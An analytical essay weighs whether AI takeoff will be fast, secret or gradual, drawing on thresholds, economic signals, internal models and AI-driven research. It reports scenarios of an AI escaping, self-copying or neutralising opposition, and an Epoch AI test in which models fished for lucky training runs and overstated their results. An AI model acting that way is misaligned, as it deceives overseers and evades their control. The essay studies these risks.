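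The example shows that such thresholds are possible, but not that AI has one. It also shows how much warning people can get from a good theory. Below the threshold, a pile multiplies a steady supply of stray neutrons by 1/(1 − k), so by ten at k = 0.9 and by a hundred at k = 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured the neutrons as they stacked the pile, and could predict when it would sustain itself. People walking past the squash court where they built it had no such warning. AI developers have no equivalent of k to measure, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even insiders can't tell how far away a threshold is.

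Their other example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two brains have the same main parts, and the most obvious difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. AI models grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, roughly a thousandfold increase in four years.

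*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives two replies to this comparison. First, evolution selected our ancestors for getting by physically and socially, not for doing science. If it had selected for science all along, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have been only somewhat worse at it than we are. Second, humans may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language, which lets a whole group share what one member invents. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this, writing that whatever pushed our ancestors over a threshold may not do the same for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

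Even if the chimpanzee comparison is sound, it gives little support to the fear that a small hidden project could overtake everyone. If a brain three or four times larger is enough to produce a leap in ability, the project with the largest model will make that leap first.

### Hardware overhang

A missing idea becomes more dangerous the longer it stays missing, because chips keep getting cheaper. When somebody has the idea, there is far more hardware around than it requires, a surplus that AI researchers call a hardware overhang. If a fixed budget buys 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before, it buys about five times as much after five years and 29 times as much after ten.

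A commenter on Byrnes's essay put the computation that a brain performs in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The commenter estimated that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. If the cost fell 1.4-fold a year before 2025, the same run would have cost about $26 billion in 1990. An individual who discovered the brain's algorithm in 2030 might therefore be able to pay for training that would have required government funding in 1990.

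Large projects also benefit from the overhang, and they can run early, wasteful versions that a small team can't. The small team is ahead only while nobody else knows of the idea.

AI Impacts also points out that easy copying does not cause a jump by itself. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of copies can appear at once, but each replaces a player that was only slightly worse. A sudden flood of highly capable AI would first require some other sudden change, such as the discovery of a single key algorithm, which Byrnes predicts. The overhang would make his scenario worse if it happened, but it is not a further reason to expect it.

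### How often one advance does the work of ten years

AI Impacts tried to find out how common such jumps have been. Its researchers take a measure of a technology's performance, extrapolate the earlier trend, and calculate how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance equaled. Chess programs made a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years. The group had not finished its search, but on measures that people had reason to care about, it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones. It judged the base rate for all technologies to be extremely low and found no convincing reason to expect a higher one for AI. However, a count of five cases does not by itself give a rate, and further searching could only raise the count.

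The method leaves out cases where a measure rises from zero. The first Xootr scooter was an infinitely large jump in the number of Xootr scooters, but it was unimportant. A new kind of AI might also be such a first and matter a great deal. AI Impacts replies that an important first should also show up in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

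A commenter on the dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano got a much higher figure after going through the histories of 50 technologies, from aviation to wind power. The commenter judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 possibly had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had a definite or possible discontinuity that the commenter rated as big. These included aviation, nuclear weapons, radar, cheap aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA.

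These ratings are quick judgements, and other readers soon found problems with them. The transistor is one of the twelve because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they competed with. According to data from the economist William Nordhaus, computing power per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959. The commenter had also described Gutenberg's press as a case of hardware overhang from Chinese printing, but later marked that story as probably wrong.

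Another reader pointed out that the 24% applies to the whole history of a technology. For a takeoff, the jump has to come as AI approaches human ability. If a technology has a 24% chance of a big jump in a century, and every decade is equally likely, the chance in any one decade is under 3%. AI's unusual features might raise or lower this figure, but 3% is a better starting point than 24%.

The jump also has to come from a small team, and at least four of the twelve (nuclear weapons, spaceflight, rockets and radar) depended on large government programmes. The Wright brothers are the best example of a small team getting ahead, since they had little money and the best flying machine in the world. They then spent their energy on suing competitors and lost their lead. Another good example is Charles Hall, who worked in a woodshed and found a way to extract aluminium cheaply with electricity in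 1886, but Paul Héroult discovered the same process in France that year.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A sudden algorithmic result in October 2026 shows how this can go when AI does the searching. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches, and at least one of the three has to be in its given position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. People had found shortcuts, but the number of steps still grew like 2^(cn), where c is a constant greater than zero. The hypothesis was that c can't be made arbitrarily close to zero.

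On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the exponent of the new running time as roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n as n grows. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

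The Claude model wrote 14 million tokens, or fragments of words, to reach its solution. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $700. A team in a basement could easily afford that, but it couldn't have bought the model, which Anthropic had built for its own research. The $700 also excludes the cost of training the model and of any attempts at problems it failed to solve. Such failures are common. Nearly three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

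Other people then quickly simplified the result. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Impagliazzo joined the group for this result and found the first version completely unreadable (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*), so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page paper with an elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own and that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in exploring and formalising them.

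Byrnes was right that a fairly simple idea can go undiscovered for decades in a field full of clever people. But he also expected language models to remain research tools, like a programming environment or a search engine, that couldn't go much beyond existing human knowledge. A Claude model went beyond that knowledge without human help. And two of the best-funded AI companies in the world made the discovery, independently and at about the same time.

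When several groups can find the same idea, keeping it secret doesn't delay the others for long. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely over a tapped line, was invented independently at least three times. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found it first and kept it secret. Ralph Merkle found a crude version, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in 1976. Diffie had been certain it was impossible, but he kept working on it partly because he had heard that somebody called Merkle thought otherwise, so even a rumour that something is possible can help a rival.

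The new 3-SAT algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules), which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of it will ever beat the methods already used on real problems. A small team could likewise have a breakthrough learning algorithm that doesn't yet run on any computer it owns. The team would then have to make the algorithm practical without outside help, because publishing would let everyone else work on it too, and O'Donnell and Kintali needed just two days to build on the 3-SAT result.

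## Would weaker AI transform the economy first?

Even if a large company reached a dangerous ability years before any small hidden project, the world might get no economic warning. That warning would come only if the second premise is true, that AI too weak to start a takeoff is already useful enough to transform the economy. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this premise in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds".

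### Christiano's argument

Christiano expects "merely very powerful" AI, which might make world output grow by 50% a year, to come before "incredibly powerful" AI, which could double output in a year. He thinks the weaker kind would probably arrive years earlier, not months or decades. The stronger kind would then appear in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people are probably alarmed. This scenario is called a "slow takeoff", which is slightly misleading because AI would affect the world more before superhuman AI exists than it would in a fast takeoff.

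One of Christiano's reasons is that investors would want to profit from weaker AI first. Suppose a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half that sum to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world, then collected six months of enormous profits. It would be strange for investors to overlook that opportunity. Christiano also expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily because developers try to make every system as useful as they can.

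If Christiano is right, a hidden team would have to keep working for several years while everyone else made fortunes from slightly weaker systems. He thought policymakers would have only a few years to understand and respond, and that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

### The test in numbers

Christiano's test requires a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling as well. If output grows by a fraction r each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, or about 23 years at 3% growth. Doubling in eight years requires about 9% annual growth, and doubling in four requires about 19%.

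Here are three invented paths for the growth of world output. In the first two, output doubles during year 8. In the third, an AI takes over in year 8, before the economy has reacted at all.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Largest four-year rise before year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 3.0-fold |
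| Late surge | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 1.5-fold |
| No surge | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.2-fold |

The gradual path passes the test because output more than doubles from the start of year 3 to the end of year 6. Observers would notice before then, since growth of 10% in year 2 would already astonish economists. The late surge fails the test, but growth of 10% and then 30% would still be obvious. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense can still come with an economic warning, though the warning might last one or two years instead of five. Only the third path gives no economic warning.

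Christiano is far from certain that takeoff will be slow. He has put the chance of output doubling in one year, with no four-year doubling before it, at about 30%, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme world at 10% to 20%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likewise gives his chance of a fast takeoff as about a third. He at first said it would be unprecedented for output to double without first doubling over a period four times as long. A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in a long-run data set, both from around the agricultural revolution. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong, though he doubts that figures for such distant times are reliable.

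### Would output stay on trend until the end?

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in an online chat in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had replied to it passage by passage. Yudkowsky expected something like the third path. In his main scenario, growth stays at 5% a year and then an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thought world output tends to return to its trend after most disturbances, but that an AI able to build its own molecular machinery could push it off the trend for good.

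Yudkowsky doubted that a technology with most of a later one's ideas would also have much of its effect. No cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. These examples are weaker than they look because each is a single product or firm. Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. In his example, a company that sells superhuman translation for six months before the end might earn a great deal, but it wouldn't double world output.

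His argument from regulation is harder to answer. By 2021 people could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. If governments cared enough about doubling output, he argued, they could open their borders and let people build houses. They don't, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless translation wouldn't remove most barriers to trade and migration, because they have nothing to do with language.

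Yudkowsky also thought Christiano's forecast required an unlikely coincidence. Somebody would have to build an AI general enough to double the world economy but unable to design a much better AI. Businesses everywhere would then have to adopt it despite the regulations. And output would have to double over four years without anyone building the better AI that would end the world.

A commenter on a later discussion replied that obstructive rules survive because they cost little when growth is 2% or 3% a year. If AI allowed growth of 20% or 30%, some countries would permit it, and others would follow once they saw they were falling behind. That seems right for a takeoff that lasts decades, but Christiano allows only a few years, and countries need time to notice that they are falling behind, change their laws and build the factories.

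Another reply was that Yudkowsky's point about regulation shows only that AI might improve gradually without much effect on output, not that a takeoff would be sudden. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by AI's abilities instead of its effect on output. He used the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighted by their economic value in 2020, whether or not anyone lets it do them. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his estimate as about three years from 20% of jobs to all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next but still very steep. Anyone who tested the models would see such progress, but whether it also appeared in output would depend on how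 fast employers adopted them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for events that would show which of them was right early enough to matter. Yudkowsky suggested that huge increases in output would support Christiano's view, and that AI soon winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would support his own. He gave a gold medal by the end of 2025 a chance of at least 16%, while Christiano at first said under 4%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had thought it about four times as likely as Christiano did, but one event can't settle much. Even Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before any massive economic effect.

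### Losing control before growth picks up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that economic output is a poor measure of how close the danger is. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some AI abilities would bring on that point and others would speed up the economy, each after a delay. Output would therefore work as an alarm only if the abilities that speed up the economy arrived first and took effect soon enough.

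Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that weaker AI would transform the economy first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many ordinary jobs more cheaply than people can, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace clerks, but its advice might be worth the money to a political faction. Conquest can also be faster than economic change, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves, so companies couldn't buy it to raise output. Instead of seizing power, an AI might only need to persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people who worry about it.

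His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. The colonized countries therefore lost their independence well before growth accelerated.

A commenter answered that growth was already remarkable by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom roughly doubled from the year 1000 to 1500, then more than doubled again by 1700, much faster than in the millennia before. The commenter compared this to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. Kokotajlo agreed that the case supported his view less than he had thought, though he still thought it plausible that the point of no return would come before growth took off.

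His two imaginary takeoffs are more convincing than the history. In the first, new inventions take years to affect output, but weaker AI is so profitable and research so visibly fast that everyone is worried. The AI neutralises its opposition before the inventions have spread, and growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This takeoff fails Christiano's test even though people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to persuade officials that their safeguards are sufficient, but too expensive to transform the economy right away, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. People have already lost control when this growth starts, so the takeoff passes the test without giving them a useful warning.

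Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world output, because investors try to anticipate future profits. However, investors can't take into account progress that a project keeps secret.

### What an output index leaves out

Statisticians measure growth by adding up very different goods, so the total can hide a large change in some of them. Suppose that a typical basket of goods costs $100, that AI can make half of it by value, and that people keep buying the two halves in the same proportions. If the goods AI makes become ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same income buys about 1.8 baskets. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same income buys just under two. AI is a thousand times better at production in the second case than in the first, but measured output is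 only about 10% higher.

Output still rises a lot in this example because AI makes half of everything. If AI could make only 5% of the basket, even free production would raise output by only about 5%. Reducing Suffering's *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* uses an economy with 100 equally important parts to explain why the world economy has never jumped as suddenly as the performance of aircraft did. If one of those parts grew tenfold in a year, the total would rise by 9%. Total output is therefore a poor way to detect a revolution in one industry, even when that industry is AI research.

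The income of the AI industry is a more sensitive measure. One contributor to the debate estimated that general AI would have an economic impact of between $10 million and $10 trillion before a fast takeoff. The low end corresponds to ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of what believers in a slow takeoff expect. The contributor guessed that the largest models would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone now spends almost ten times that on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. AI can no longer go from earning nothing to ruling the world. But an industry that earned $1 trillion a year would still be only about 1% of world output, so most of the range remains open.

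### Too little time to spread

The sooner superhuman AI arrives, the weaker the case for a slow takeoff. Suppose that world output doubles within a year once superhuman AI exists. To pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, weaker systems must already have doubled output over four years. They have plenty of time to spread if superhuman AI is twenty years away, but if it is three years away, the four-year doubling must have started at least a year ago.

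The required growth rate rises quickly as the time runs out. With four years left, output has to grow by about 19% a year. If it grows by only 3% a year in the meantime, the required rate rises to about 25% with three years left, 37% with two, and 83% with one. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI within two or three years should therefore expect a fast takeoff, unless businesses are about to adopt existing AI at an unprecedented speed.

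Better research tools could shorten the time further. Kokotajlo suggests that before a tool that could raise economic growth above 3% has done so, developers may have used it to build better tools, and used those to build a dangerous one. A commenter elsewhere said that statisticians might never record such a takeoff, because the measure would be obsolete before anyone collected the data.

Some people think a takeoff has already begun, since AI speeds up programming and mathematics even though it still fails at things most people can do. One commenter replied that if it has, Christiano would call it a fast takeoff. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI would have transformed the world beforehand, and the commenter did not think this had happened.

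### Organisations set the pace

The opposite view is that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each stage can move only so fast, so they expect the great economic effects to take decades, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

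In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it, or may not use it for anything important. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, under 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. According to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of the workforce's total hours.

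Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and use has grown since, but the argument about organisations has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, assume AI will improve rapidly but still expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They also ask how regulators could make testing faster. If regulators succeed, drugs will reach patients sooner, but reforming an institution also takes time.

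The *AI 2027* team answered the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that safety concerns slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work. They cited a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The team replied that doctors had started using ChatGPT anyway, often without asking the hospital, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. The gap between that figure and the 12% above probably reflects different samples and questions. More importantly, the team argued that the boldest users determine how quickly AI matters. In their scenario these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own models for research without the kind of approval a hospital might require, and the team thinks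 the resulting superhuman AI could help the company overcome the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

This answer is persuasive about AI research, where a company can change its own methods in weeks. But it does little to show that changes in the wider economy would give warning of a takeoff. If a few bold users are enough to start one, hospitals, builders and shops may still be working much as before when it happens.

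In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025, authors from both groups predicted that AI would spread gradually through the economy until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so some of them expected the world to look ordinary until about a year before strong AGI. They allowed that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier, especially if the last stretch of progress towards strong AGI took longer.

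### An alarm that may never ring

Both groups expect close to ordinary growth for the next few years, but for opposite reasons. *AI 2027* predicts that weaker AI won't have long enough to transform the economy before something far stronger arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will have decades to do so, and that organisations will need most of that time to put it to use. A year of 3% growth would therefore be almost no evidence about which group is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the same problem in the data on adoption and productivity. People have taken up AI exceptionally fast, yet there is no clear effect on the economy as a whole. That could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that it is at an early stage of a large change, as electricity was during the decades before it measurably raised productivity.

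Rapid growth would be much more informative. If world output grew by 10% in a year, and not as a recovery from a recent slump, it would be hard to explain without AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their forecast. Rapid growth would therefore be a fairly reliable warning sign, but its absence shouldn't reassure anyone. Given Christiano's own 30%, output might provide little or no warning even if he is right about most things, and the argument from short timelines raises that figure for anyone who expects superhuman AI soon.

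Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on output for early warning either. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. With Bommasani, they plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly for early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But outsiders can run such tests only on models that companies let them use.

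## Could a large project take off out of public view?

If a frontier project keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders can't test it. If a company did this while its AI was improving itself, the third premise, that outsiders can see how far the leading projects have got, would fail. The diffusion lag wouldn't slow such a company, because it has the chips, staff and money that a small hidden project lacks.

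### The feedback loop

When a company uses AI to do AI research, better AI does more research, which produces better AI. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that much depends on whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality.

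Suppose that quality doubles r times whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling in quality lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2. If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones go like this:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for a 16-fold gain |
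|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 | 60 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.2 months |

The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about fourteen months, so a real project would hit some other limit first. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research suggest that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

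The table leaves out the time and computation that AI researchers need for experiments. If experiments took up a fifth of a project's time and nobody could shorten them, AI that did everything else instantly would speed up research only fivefold. Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, built a model that includes both the returns to research and such limits. In March 2025 he estimated that the loop would most likely produce three years of progress in one year, and might produce as many as ten. The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has recently grown more than threefold a year. Three years of that growth in a single year would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million, and each would also be smarter.

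In a second loop, AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips train and run more AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence for this hardware loop is stronger than for the loop in algorithms. The hardware loop is also much easier to see, because it requires paying customers and new factories, while the loop in algorithms can start in existing data centres.

### Takeoffs of days and takeoffs of months

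In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how little outsiders might notice of a takeoff. He treated the speed of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, so improvement speeds up unless further gains get harder just as quickly.

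Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, which last decades or centuries, from moderate ones of months or years and fast ones of minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, people might see nothing odd until they had already lost, so the outcome would depend on precautions they had taken beforehand. Bostrom thought the first project would almost certainly finish a fast takeoff before a second project began its own.

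According to 80,000 Hours, few people still expect AI to take off overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. People who expect a faster takeoff now typically imagine an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, during which daily life outside the data centre looks much the same.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells such a story month by month. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1 in its own research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. It releases Agent-1 only after competitors' public models have caught up with its previous model. By January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the pace of improvement.

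In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company decides not to release it, which also suits its plan to focus on research. Only the team responsible, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do. In July the company releases a cheaper, weaker version of its next model to the public. By September its newest internal system has sped up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, and most people first hear of that system in October, when a newspaper reports on a leaked memo.

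One critic objected that the real leaders were much closer together than this, and would stay close because researchers change jobs, publish results and talk to one another at parties. One of the scenario's authors agreed that the race was tighter than expected, but still thought that in a few years one company might lead by a couple of months. In a tight race, a company that hides its best model can't stay far ahead of its rivals for long. But several companies can hide their best models at the same time, and the public's knowledge then lags behind what all of them have built.

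### Models that stay inside

Anthropic's researchers were using a model called Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026. In April the company gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software, but withheld it from everyone else because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks. The public first got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, so Anthropic's staff had a head start of at least ten weeks. The public then lost access for a time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported in late June that a US export-control directive had made Fable 5 unavailable, and that OpenAI was offering its own new model only to "trusted partners".

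In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos had been. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

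OpenAI has held models back because of what it found in tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how the company slowed the release of its Astra model in August, which posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September the company decided to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. It then shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Reuters reported that this model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in mid-November.

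The gap may have grown since then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

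Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and "far more powerful" is vague. But mathematicians can check some of these models' work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude. The sources also said that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

All of these models became public knowledge within months, which gives the third premise some support, though less than it seems, because outsiders can't list the models that stayed secret.

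### How much AI research AI already does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, and over 90% in September, according to the company's securities filing in October. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has modelled why research doesn't speed up as much as coding does. If coding is half of a researcher's work and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding can only double the pace of research. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, like the 800 fixes Claude made in April that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

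The share of research that Claude leads is a more informative measure. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts that share at about 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and had Claude study how much AI contributed to each kind. A separate Claude model then rated them on a six-level scale. Having Claude grade Claude is a weakness of the method, but the same bias would have to have grown enormously in six months to explain the whole rise.

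Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using roughly $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

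*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent something as good as a recent human method. That method lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and a strong existing method to beat. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after Epoch AI corrected for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

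Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then overstated their results. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the benefit of automating research. Two newer models still couldn't fully match the method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

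These results are consistent if AI can already do most of the steps in research but can't yet be trusted with a whole project. That is enough to speed up research, but not enough for AI to keep improving itself without people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly puts Sol and two smaller models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet according to The Decoder, Sol carried out the final stage of training for one of the smaller models on its own, from a fairly vague instruction.

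METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many tests (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make very significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

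*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that events are several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. A rough calculation supports this. The scenario measures how much AI speeds up progress in algorithms, which it takes to be about half of all progress, with more computation providing the rest. If overall progress has doubled and computation contributes as much as before, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of that speedup, it has raised the pace of algorithmic progress about 2.6-fold, close to the scenario's figure for Agent-2 in January 2027. Yet by November 2025 the scenario's authors expected strong AGI only in the 2030s.

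Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as before and a plausible case that AI is the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But compounding requires high returns to research, and a single speedup of uncertain size is weak evidence that returns will stay high.

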